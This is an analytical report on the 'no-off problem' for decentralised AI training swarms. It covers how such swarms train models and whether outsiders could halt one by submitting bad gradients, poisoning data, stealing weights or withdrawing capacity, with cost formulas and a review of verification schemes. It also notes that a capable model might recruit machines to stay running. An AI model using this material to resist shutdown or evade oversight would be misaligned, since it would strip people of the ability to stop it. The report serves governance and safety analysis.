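# Physical disruption as a way to halt a decentralised AI model once its work is exactly verified

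## How a swarm trains and runs a model

A swarm is a network of independently owned computers, called nodes, that together train or run one artificial intelligence (AI) model without a central operator. Most large models sit in data centres that one company owns or rents, and that company can switch them off. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) uses the term "no-off problem" for the lack of such an owner in a swarm. Alexander Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a company that builds swarms, thought outsiders could still wreck a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad work. But if the swarm could check everybody's work almost perfectly and with little overhead, he wrote, this would no longer be possible, and physical measures such as disrupting communication infrastructure might be all that remained. Whether he was right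 depends a good deal on what each node holds and what it has to send to the others.

### Weights, steps and gradients

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The procedure runs through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with its own weights and passes on the results, which are called activations.

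Training begins with random weights. At each step, the machines run a batch of text through the layers and measure the loss, which is how far the model's predictions are from the real text. They then work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. They adjust each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then move to the next batch. Periodically, they save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume.

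In a data centre, thousands of chips split each batch between them and pool their gradients after every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one full set of gradients would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Every swarm therefore needs to send less data, and there are two main ways to divide the work.

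### Whole copies, averaged now and then

In data-parallel training, every node holds a replica of the entire model and trains it on its own share of the text. The replicas drift apart unless the nodes reconcile them. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method that makes reconciliation rare. All nodes start a round from the same weights, θ. Node r then takes many training steps alone, arrives at its own weights θ_r, and sends out only the difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. The nodes average these differences and update the shared model:

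θ_new = θ − α × (average of all Δ_r)

Here α sets the size of the move. If α is 1, the new shared model is simply the average of everyone's separate models. (DiLoCo proper adds a refinement to this last step.)

Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 training steps without communicating and lose only a little quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500. Efficiency falls as nodes are added. Going from one node to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates, by an extrapolation it calls naive, that a swarm of 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation of a centralised run to get the same result.

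The nodes that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 7 minutes synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run, for a model seven times larger, in which nodes worked for 20 minutes and then synchronised in 70 seconds. Compressing the differences made the shorter pause possible. Each node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over into later rounds. This reduced the traffic by a factor of more than 146, counting the bits that record where each value belongs.

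A node that holds all of a large model needs more memory than a laptop has. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips.

### One stage per node

The other approach splits the model itself into stages, which are groups of consecutive layers. Each node holds one stage, and several other nodes usually hold the same one. In 2023, Max Ryabinin and colleagues developed a version for unreliable machines called SWARM parallelism. The largest recent example read in detail for this report is Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained it over 40 days with 330 contributed nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026).

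Pluralis-8B had seven stages. Light coordinating programs, which the paper calls trainers, hold no weights and need no graphics card. A trainer sends a piece of text to an available node in the first stage, collects the activations, forwards them to a node in the second stage, and continues until the last stage computes the loss. It then goes back through the same nodes in reverse order. Each node receives the gradient for its own output, computes and keeps the gradients for its own weights, and returns the gradient that the previous stage needs. When the nodes of a stage have together processed 2,048 samples, each one updates its weights. To stay close to one another, the replicas of a stage average a rotating 5 per cent of their weights every 20 updates, which covers the whole stage once every 400 updates.

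If a node drops out, the trainers route around it. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run, and training continued. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a centralised run on H100 chips.

Stage-based training requires more communication than DiLoCo because activations must cross the internet for every piece of text. Pluralis reduces this traffic by compressing the activations about a hundredfold. The ratio of computation to traffic also improves with size, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles what each stage has to send but quadruples what it has to compute. Even so, nodes needed a connection of at least 200 megabits a second and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds to join the run. A stage node stops contributing as soon as it loses its connection, whereas a node with a whole copy of the model can be disconnected for 20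 minutes without losing anything.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid this constraint by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that no gradient has to travel between blocks. Their experiments are small, so they give better evidence that the idea can work than that it will work at scale.

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass. With BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers each load part of a model and answer requests together. A model with 70 billion parameters runs at up to 6 tokens a second, which is slow but fast enough for a chatbot. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) presents newer software that also splits a model across several machines when it is too large for one.

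### Who coordinates

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of multi-site training that policy discussions often group together as "decentralised". Distributed training uses computers in several distant places under one coordinating entity. Decentralised training uses computers that a community provides and has no coordinating entity.

Large AI companies already train single models across several data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity to one place. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. A government that wanted to stop such a run would know which company to contact. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training,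 even counting runs spread over many sites.

The word "decentralised" is also ambiguous, because a network can have two kinds of centre. Kryś and colleagues call a network algorithmically centralised if all synchronisation passes through one server, and operationally centralised if an organisation assigns the work, monitors the nodes and manages resources. In July 2025 they found no training protocol that had eliminated both.

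The runs published since then have not eliminated both either. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the participants' contributions and chose which ones entered each round's average. Participants exchanged their updates through storage buckets at one company, Cloudflare, and the scheme ran on an existing blockchain, Bittensor. Pluralis-8B depended more on its operator, Pluralis. A single service, the Authorizer, admitted every node and issued it a credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a node by declining to renew its credential. Pluralis's own machines did all the averaging. They also ran the first and last stages, without which no text could get through the model, so Pluralis could have ended the run quickly. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

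Some of what a fully decentralised swarm needs already exists. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey, treats averaging among peers without a central server as one of two standard options. Running the swarm is harder, because somebody has to keep out saboteurs, balance the stages and store the checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues still name a protocol with no central orchestration as their goal. Developers are therefore still working towards the swarm in Long's argument, which has no operator to contact, and the argument is best read as a claim about what happens if they succeed.

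### Keeping the weights inside

The two ways of dividing the work differ in how much of the model each node holds, which matters more for halting a model than bandwidth does. When every node holds the whole model, every participant has a copy, and Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that one bad actor is then enough to extract it. A node that holds a single stage needs only the activations coming in and the gradient coming back, and never has to see the other nodes' weights.

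Long's interest in this is commercial. Training is expensive, and he expects people to contribute hardware at scale only if they own a share of the result and can charge for its use. If anyone could copy the weights, nobody would pay the swarm.

Stages alone do not guarantee secrecy. A patient thief could join, copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and land in a different stage, until the collection was complete. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, set out to make such a collection worthless. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U. At regular intervals the first node draws a random invertible matrix T, replaces V by VT, and sends T and its inverse to its neighbour, which replaces U by T⁻¹U. Both then discard T. Because

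VT × T⁻¹U = VU,

the model as a whole computes exactly what it did before. But a V copied on Monday no longer fits a U copied on Tuesday. To join them, the thief would need the product of all the random matrices drawn in between, and the nodes have thrown those away. A waiting period on joining stops anyone from hopping between stages fast enough to catch two consecutive versions.

On two models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left the quality of predictions almost unchanged. Making a change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3 per cent. The best attack the paper reports was to stitch together mismatched stages and retrain the result, which used at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. That is a serious deterrent, but it falls short of Long's own 2024 definition, which required extraction to take more computing power than training the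 model from scratch.

The protection also depends on the thief holding a small share of the nodes. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a full set at about (pRT)^S without the random matrices and about (T − 2)(3pR)^S with them, where p is the thief's share of all nodes, R is the number of replicas of each stage, S is the number of stages and T is now the number of intervals that have passed. If there are 20 stages with 10 replicas each, a thief who holds 1 per cent of the nodes is likely to succeed after about ten intervals without the matrices, but has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance after a million intervals with them.

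If each stage has 100 replicas, the same 1 per cent amounts to 20 nodes, an average of one per stage. The formula then offers no protection, because the thief may well hold a complete and matching set at a single moment. Adding replicas helps a swarm survive the loss of nodes, but it also makes the weights easier to steal unless the swarm restricts which stages a participant may hold. A state with a large budget need not be a small participant, so it might be able to obtain the weights of a swarm it could not stop.

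There is no sign that Pluralis-8B used these random matrices, and Pluralis had access to the complete model. It ran two of the seven stages itself, and its nodes saved checkpoints of the five middle stages to cloud storage. Contributors could join only those five stages and loaded their starting weights from the checkpoints.

Other swarms do not keep their weights secret. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B's intermediate and final checkpoints under an Apache licence, which lets anyone download, alter and run them. In Hivemind, an older volunteer project, anyone may extract the weights once training ends. Shutting down every machine that trained such a model would still leave working copies on computers outside the swarm. However, Kryś and colleagues note that running a large model for many users takes specialised hardware, most of it in data centres, so downloading published weights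 is not enough to run a service at scale.

### How large swarms have become

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, that gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Run | Division of work | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
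|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Whole copies | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved only; up to 14 nodes at once |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Whole copies | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open; about 17 contributing per round, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Seven stages | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open, subject to admission checks; 330 contributed nodes |

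Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. Pluralis-8B came four months later and used roughly a nineteenth of the computation, although it had many more participants, with much weaker machines. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, so no government would have had cause to halt Covenant-72B.

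In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch described, so if the frontier has kept growing at its recent rate of five times a year, the gap today is probably more than a thousandfold. Decentralised runs had been growing faster, at about 20 times a year since 2020, though a run of Pluralis-8B's size is too small to continue that trend. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years, and Epoch thought it unlikely that swarms would catch up this decade.

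Epoch sees gathering enough hardware, rather than bandwidth, as the main obstacle. At the time, the world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest data centres each had the equivalent of around 300,000. A swarm could outgrow any of them with a modest fraction of the total, but it has to persuade the hardware's owners to take part. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The roughly $30 billion invested in Bitcoin mining equipment would buy a site capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier training run in late 2025.

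Long is more bullish, comparing electricity instead of money. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 H100s draw at full power. This shows that payment can assemble an enormous network. It is weaker evidence about training, because mining machines cannot train a model and the swarm's members would have to buy much more expensive chips. Epoch's comparison by cost is the better guide, and it still allows for swarms 30 to 3,000 times larger than those of 2025.

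### Three meanings of "halt"

To halt a swarm can mean stopping its training, stopping anyone from using the model, or destroying the weights.

When training stops, the weights remain, and anyone with the latest checkpoint and enough hardware can continue from there. Stopping training therefore only delays it unless something prevents the nodes from regrouping.

Stopping the use of a model is harder than stopping its training, because running a model takes much less hardware. A few well-equipped machines can run a model that took dozens of participants months to train. If the weights are public, those machines need not be connected to the original swarm, and an external actor (any outsider who wants the model stopped) would have to find them separately.

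Destroying the weights means eliminating every usable copy, including checkpoints. This is already impossible in practice for Covenant-72B. A swarm with unextractable weights is more vulnerable to such a loss because its model exists only as matching stages. If every replica of one stage disappeared and nobody had saved a checkpoint, the remaining nodes would hold an incomplete model and could replace the missing stage only by further training.

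The sabotage Long had in mind, joining the swarm and contributing bad gradients, works only against training. When a finished model is running, misbehaving nodes can spoil the answers that pass through them, but they don't change the weights on other nodes. Outsiders who want to stop a finished model therefore need another method, even while the checking of work is still imperfect.

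## How verification removes the option of spoiling the training

A swarm's model keeps operating as long as enough nodes stay online to hold it. Long argues that all the participants would have to withdraw within a short time to stop it, and he gives two reasons to doubt that they would. A model good enough to influence people could recruit more machines, whether or not it is self-aware. And if a swarm shares its earnings, participants earn more from a more capable model. They would have to give up that income just when the model had become valuable, and newcomers would have to turn it down.

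If the swarm checks only some of the work and punishes bad work with a fine, an outsider with a large budget can keep joining the run, submitting bad gradients and paying the fines. Long calls this a model derailment attack. It would not be profitable, but he regards it as a possible emergency measure. Near-perfect verification at low cost would prevent such attacks, and physical intervention then "may be the only remaining option".

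Long made this claim cautiously, writing "may" and giving the point a single paragraph. His only example was communication infrastructure, and he did not discuss chips or electricity. His conclusion also requires every other kind of digital interference to fail, including kinds that correct work does not prevent, and he does not argue for that. Long founded Pluralis, and the same paper concludes that swarms reduce the risks of AI overall, because their training methods are public, many people share in governing them, and no single company controls access. He presents the no-off problem as the most significant long-term risk weighing against these benefits.

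Swarm builders want good verification for reasons unrelated to governments. If a swarm pays for work, some people will fake it. And if a government can derail a run, a rival or vandal spending the same amount can too. Builders therefore can't leave verification weak so that governments can exploit it in an emergency, and the weakness will last only until they fix it.

### What it costs to get bad work accepted

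Suppose a node deposits a stake S with each update, and the swarm catches a bad update with probability q. A saboteur loses the stake each time the swarm catches one, and then tries again. On average there are q/(1 − q) failures for each success, so each accepted bad update costs

S × q / (1 − q)

With a stake of $1,000, the cost rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Chance of catching a bad update (q) | Cost of one accepted bad update | Cost of 1,000 |
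|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $111 | $111,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $9 million |
| 0.99 | $99,000 | $99 million |
| 0.999 | $999,000 | $999 million |
| 1 | Not possible at any price | Not possible at any price |

The formula leaves out some smaller costs and gains. The saboteur has to rent machines and create new identities after a ban, but may also collect payment for bad updates that pass. Producing the bad updates costs almost nothing, since they can be random numbers.

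A check that deters people from cheating for profit can be nearly useless against saboteurs. Suppose an honest update takes $5 of computing, and the swarm checks one update in a hundred, with a fine that averages $10 per faked update. Someone who wants to make money will do the work, because faking it is more expensive. A saboteur pays about $10 for each bad update that gets through, only $5 more than an honest participant spends on an update.

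The check also has to be very close to perfect. If it catches 99 per cent of bad updates, getting a thousand accepted costs $99 million, which a rich government could find if it believed a model was dangerous. The swarm could demand larger stakes, because the cost rises in proportion to S. But honest participants have to lock up the same money, which Long lists as a drawback of staking, and they lose it whenever the check wrongly rejects their work. With a $1,000 stake, wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of honest updates costs honest nodes an average of $10 per update. Very high stakes are therefore practical only if the check almost never rejects honest updates.

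### How much damage an accepted update does

In a plain average of 100 updates, a single node can shift the result by any amount by sending an update 100 times that size. Swarms can defend against this with robust averaging, which discards or limits updates far from the rest. This slows training somewhat but forces the saboteur to get many bad updates into the same round, each at the price given by the formula.

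Long's survey of these methods found them weaker in practice than in theory. Researchers have designed attacks that make the model effectively useless without violating the mathematical guarantees. The guarantee of one of the more general schemes holds only when at most 9.09 per cent of nodes are malicious. The schemes also do not carry over to training in stages.

Rollback also limits the damage. If the loss suddenly jumps, the swarm can return to its last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every hour and a derailment takes ten accepted updates. At q = 0.99 and S = $1,000, the saboteur pays $990,000 to set the run back by at most an hour, and nearly $24 million a day to keep it from advancing. Rollback only works if somebody notices the damage and can tell which checkpoint came before it. Slow sabotage that makes the model slightly worse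 every day could spoil the checkpoints too.

### Recomputing a sample

The simplest way to check a node's work is to have another node repeat it. In the staking schemes that Long describes, checkers recompute only an occasional update, and some designs pay them a jackpot for finding an error so that they keep looking when errors are rare.

Even two honest nodes rarely get exactly the same answer, because computers round as they add, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums between thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split them differently. The checker therefore has to accept any answer that is close enough.

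*TAO* (2025) describes a careful version of this, with a separate margin for each type of operation, based on the worst rounding error the arithmetic allows and on errors measured in practice. The scheme withstood the attacks tested in the accompanying study, and it lets nodes run their normal software at full speed. But a saboteur can still shift every result by as much as the margin allows, so the verification is not strictly exact, however narrow the margins are.

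Choosing which work to recompute is also difficult. An earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, rechecked the stretches of training in which the weights had changed most. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) notes that other researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

### Watching the traffic between stages

Pluralis has developed a check for stage-based training that repeats none of the work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, whose co-authors include Long, place verifier nodes between the stages, where the coordinating programs already handle all the traffic. A verifier keeps a running average, m, of what normally comes through:

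m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × (average of the latest results)

With β = 0.9 for activations, the average changes by a tenth of the difference at each step. The verifier measures how far each node's result is from m in four ways, one of which is the share of numbers with the opposite sign. Results beyond a threshold count as violations. A node is banned after five violations, or immediately if it exceeds the threshold a hundredfold. The threshold adjusts itself to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 per cent. This needs little computing. A verifier costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a training machine.

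Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on models of up to 4 billion parameters, the largest on 176 nodes. In most tests, at least a quarter of the nodes were malicious. They report F1 scores above 90 per cent, a measure that combines the share of flagged nodes that were malicious with the share of malicious nodes that were flagged. Scores were lower in harder tests, such as 87 to 90 per cent against a mixture of attacks. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.6 per cent because SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. It also completely missed some attacks on gradients, such as flipping the signs of random entries.

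Those misses matter less than they seem to. In the main set of tests, the method caught every attacker whose attack was strong enough to push the loss above 7, compared with 3.82 in an undisturbed run. The sign-flippers who escaped raised it to 3.99 at most. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability (as a geometric average), so these attackers made the model worse without ruining it. The q in the cost formula should be the chance of catching a *harmful* update, and for SENTINEL that is much higher than the F1 scores suggest.

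The method's assumptions are a bigger problem. The verifiers must be trustworthy, only honest nodes may take part in the first thousand or so steps, and attackers must make up less than half of every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's coordinator to run the verifiers, which would give the network a central operator again, and they leave volunteer-run verifiers to future work.

An external actor could also outnumber the honest nodes. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a bound on how many malicious nodes a swarm can tolerate when it assigns nodes to stages at random. Under this bound, with 20 stages of 100 replicas each, every stage has an honest majority with 99 per cent probability if no more than about 610 of the 2,000 nodes are malicious. Renting another 2,000 machines at $1.21 an hour would cost about $58,000 a day. The swarm could require a stake from each machine, but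 an actor whose machines behave honestly until they form a majority would not lose any stakes before then.

### Settling disputes between nodes

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the decentralised computing company Gensyn, aim for exact results. Their method, Verde, gives the same task to at least two nodes and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong.

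The nodes record hashes of their work. A hash is a short fingerprint of a large file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same fingerprint. Suppose two nodes start from the same weights, run 8,000 training steps and end up with different weights. The dispute then proceeds as follows.

1. Each node sends the referee 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ, say at step 2,800. The nodes agreed at step 2,400, so the error lies in between.
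2. The nodes rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They then rerun the first 20 on which they differ and send a hash for each. The referee now knows the exact step where they parted.
3. A training step consists of a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each one, the nodes provide hashes of what went in and what came out, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
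4. If the nodes name different operations, the referee looks at the agreed design of the model. If they claim different inputs, it traces those inputs back to something both nodes had already accepted. If only the outputs differ, it performs that one operation itself.

With 20 hashes per round, the nodes repeat less than 6 per cent of the original work. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

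This verification depends on honest nodes getting identical answers to the last bit. Otherwise, the referee would mistake rounding differences for cheating. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. On an A100, a data-centre chip, RepOps increased the time to run a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by 58 per cent and the time to train it by 67 per cent. On the older and smaller T4, it increased training time by 374 per cent.

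Because two nodes each do all the training, the total GPU time is about 3.3 times that of unchecked training on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. These figures somewhat understate the overhead, because RepOps works in 32-bit precision, while large models usually train in faster 16-bit formats. Exactness adds much less overhead on identical machines, but a swarm made up of whatever hardware people own can't count on having them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead of bit-for-bit repeatability at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight H100s.

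Verde also needs at least one honest node for each task. If all of them return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) note in *Refereed Learning* that protocols of this type often seem to work even when both sides are self-interested, provided their goals conflict. Two nodes owned by the same saboteur don't have conflicting goals. Suppose an external actor owns 10 per cent of the nodes and the swarm gives each task to two nodes at random. The saboteur will control both nodes in one task out of a hundred. It can recognise when its nodes share a task and cheat only then, so it never forfeits a stake. Adding a third node per task would reduce this to one in a thousand, but the swarm would have to do all the work a third time. The swarm could instead let anybody challenge a published result, as some blockchains do, but then it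 has to pay people to check the results.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also argue that checkpoint-based verification, such as Verde, is ineffective when nodes train in stages. Corrupted activations pass directly into the next stage, where the errors can grow, and some attacks cause damage within a few steps. By the time two checkpoints fail to match, honest nodes have already learned from the bad results. This is a good argument against relying on late checks alone, but even after the delay a swarm could still identify the culprit, take its stake and roll back the training. The more basic difficulty is that RepOps runs on one chip at a time, and Arun and colleagues left models split across several machines to future work.

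A swarm can check everything immediately if it accepts a slower run. Half of the nodes can repeat the other half's work as it happens. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit this approach with catching every attack in their comparison, but it cut throughput from 12,966 tokens a second to 6,483. They reject it as wasteful, and for a commercial swarm it probably is. Participants who expected a government to attack their swarm might consider the slowdown worthwhile.

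### Proofs that need no second node

A cryptographic proof would not need another honest node. The node that does the work attaches a short certificate that the result follows from the agreed inputs, and anyone can check the certificate in far less time than the work took. If the node cheated, the certificate has only a negligible chance of passing. Many of these systems are zero-knowledge proofs, which also keep the weights and data secret.

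To make a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values, so that it can't change them afterwards. The verifier then asks random questions. For example, a matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^30 terms (about a billion) to 30 short rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number, and the prover must give an answer consistent with everything it said before. A prover that started from a false total will almost certainly contradict itself.

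A proof is quick to check, but making one takes far more computation than the work it proves. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the ratio at 10,000 or more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reports the best recent measurements. They cover single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on without changing the original weights, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving each step took between 38 and 253 seconds, or 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At 5,000 times, the machines that trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days would need about 550 years to prove their work.

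Proving full training would take longer still. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and found that restricting training to an add-on makes the set of equations about ten times smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimated overhead of roughly 500,000 times for proving training in general. Liang, Guo and colleagues conclude in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. They instead prove how well a finished checkpoint performs on test text, which takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. A swarm could use this proof to pick a sound checkpoint to return to, but the proof wouldn't show which node had spoiled the others.

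Another way to save money is to prove only a sample of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish hashes throughout training and later prove whichever steps an auditor picks at random. They expect a working demonstration within about 36 months, and estimate that it would slow training by less than 10 per cent. They want to stop companies from lying about how they trained a model, and sampling suits that well. If the auditor picks 1 per cent of steps, a company that faked 500 of them has a 99.3 per cent chance of being caught, but a saboteur who needs only one bad update has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. Auditors would also have to attach monitoring devices to the network inside a data centre, and the plan does not yet cover training across several data centres, let alone thousands of homes.

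Proofs have advanced much further for running models than for training them. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that most research concerned finished models. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. They also list a commercial system, Attestable, that produces 53 proven tokens a second from a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100. This system would protect users from false answers, but it does not protect a training run.

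The technique behind Attestable could matter for training, however. It uses 8-bit whole numbers, whose sums are the same in whatever order a chip adds them. If large models could train in such a format, proofs would take less computation. Honest nodes would also no longer disagree because of rounding, which would reduce the computation Verde needs. Xia and colleagues list the accuracy of training in these formats as an open question.

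### Trusting the chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter, and then sign a statement of what they ran. The node still does the work only once, at close to normal speed. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a sample of them inside secure hardware. It adds 11 to 36 per cent to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, which is the number Pluralis-8B processed for each weight update.

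The swarm then has to trust the company that made the chip, so it depends on a central supplier even though it has no central operator. If a government can compel that company to sign false statements, or can break the sealed area on machines it owns, it can submit bad work that looks certified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make such hardware, and that chips designed specifically for verifying training would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

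### How close exact verification is

| Method | Extra cost | Who has to be honest | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with stakes | Depends on how much the swarm rechecks | The checkers | Unchecked work and small errors |
| SENTINEL | Small | The verifiers and most nodes in every stage | Weak attacks |
| Immediate duplication | Half the speed | One node in each pair | Bad work by colluding pairs |
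| Verde with RepOps | 3.3 to 9.5 times the cost in total | One node per task | Bad work by colluding nodes |
| Proofs of training | At least 5,000 times the cost | Nobody | Practically nothing |
| Sampled checks in secure hardware | 11 to 36 per cent | The chip maker | Unsampled work |

No method can yet verify training exactly without a large amount of extra computation. Only proofs reject every wrong result without relying on anyone's honesty, and in measurements from early 2025 and late 2026, proving training took about 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself, although the two measurements used different tasks. A saboteur can therefore still get bad work accepted.

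But this helps an external actor less than it appears to, because a swarm can make derailment expensive without proofs. SENTINEL already stops the crude attacks that would ruin a run quickly. Duplication stops nearly everything from a saboteur who owns few nodes, and a determined swarm could afford it. Neither method can handle an opponent who supplies a large share of the machines. A saboteur's expense is therefore shifting from paying fines to owning nodes. Derailment remains practical against swarms the size of Pluralis-8B, but would become very expensive against one large enough to train a frontier model.

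## Other ways to stop a swarm without touching its hardware

The only digital attack on a swarm that Long considered was submitting bad work. Exact verification would block that attack, but it proves only that a node ran the assigned computation on certain inputs and reported the true result. The inputs may still be worthless, the node may later disappear, and the participants may vote for different rules. Outsiders can also put pressure on the people and companies a swarm depends on, such as its developers, the exchanges that trade its token and the hosts that rent it machines.

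It is therefore too strong to call physical disruption the only way to stop a swarm, but none of these alternatives would do so reliably. Most would slow or interrupt training, very few would keep people from using a finished model, and a careful designer can weaken nearly all of them, with some trade-offs.

### Correct work on poor data

A verified gradient is the correct gradient for some piece of text. If the node also picks the text, a saboteur can pass verification while training the model on useless text.

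Suppose a fraction p of the training text is junk, and the model learns the mixture perfectly. The probability it gives to a good document x is then

q(x) = (1 − p) × P_good(x) + p × P_junk(x) ≥ (1 − p) × P_good(x)

Here P_good(x) is the probability that a perfect model of the good text would give the document, and P_junk(x) is the same for the junk. If half the text is junk, a good document is still at least half as likely as before. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that lowers the probability of each token by at most about 0.07 per cent on average, because the model learns to tell junk from good text and predicts each separately. The bigger loss is time, since the run takes about twice as long when half the computation goes on junk.

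Real models fall short of this ideal. Junk data uses up some of their capacity, and a saboteur might find text whose correct gradient pushes the weights in a harmful direction. But the saboteur can no longer send made-up numbers, and the swarm can still limit outliers and roll back the model. Poor data is better suited to planting a narrow fault, such as wrong answers on one subject, which doesn't stop the model from running.

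A swarm can close most of this gap by choosing the text each node trains on. It publishes a fixed dataset with a hash of each part, assigns the parts to nodes at random, and checks the input along with the computation. Long expects swarms to use a publicly known mix of data, and counts this as a safety advantage because users can see what went into the model. In a swarm that splits the model's layers into stages run by different nodes, the nodes in the middle handle only activations, so they never choose any text. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest workers run the first and last layers, which process the data and compute the loss.

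A swarm is still exposed to bad training data if the data are private. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised training could use conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings that their owners would not give to an AI company. If the data never leave the owner's computer, nobody else can judge their quality, and a proof shows only that the owner trained on the files they had committed to. The swarm can test each update on text of its own before accepting it, and limit how much any one participant contributes. Those measures would catch data that make the model worse in general, but could easily miss a narrow fault.

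### Supplying capacity and then withdrawing it

Checking a node's work cannot stop the node from leaving. An outsider could therefore supply much of a swarm's capacity, do honest work for a while, and then disconnect all its machines at once.

An outsider who adds machines to the swarm and then withdraws them does damage only if those machines have displaced other people's. Otherwise the swarm returns to where it started. Displacement could happen if the protocol turns newcomers away once it reaches a maximum number of replicas, or if it splits a fixed payment among everyone who works. In the second case, an outsider who brings nine machines for every existing one would cut the other participants' income by 90 per cent, and many of them would leave.

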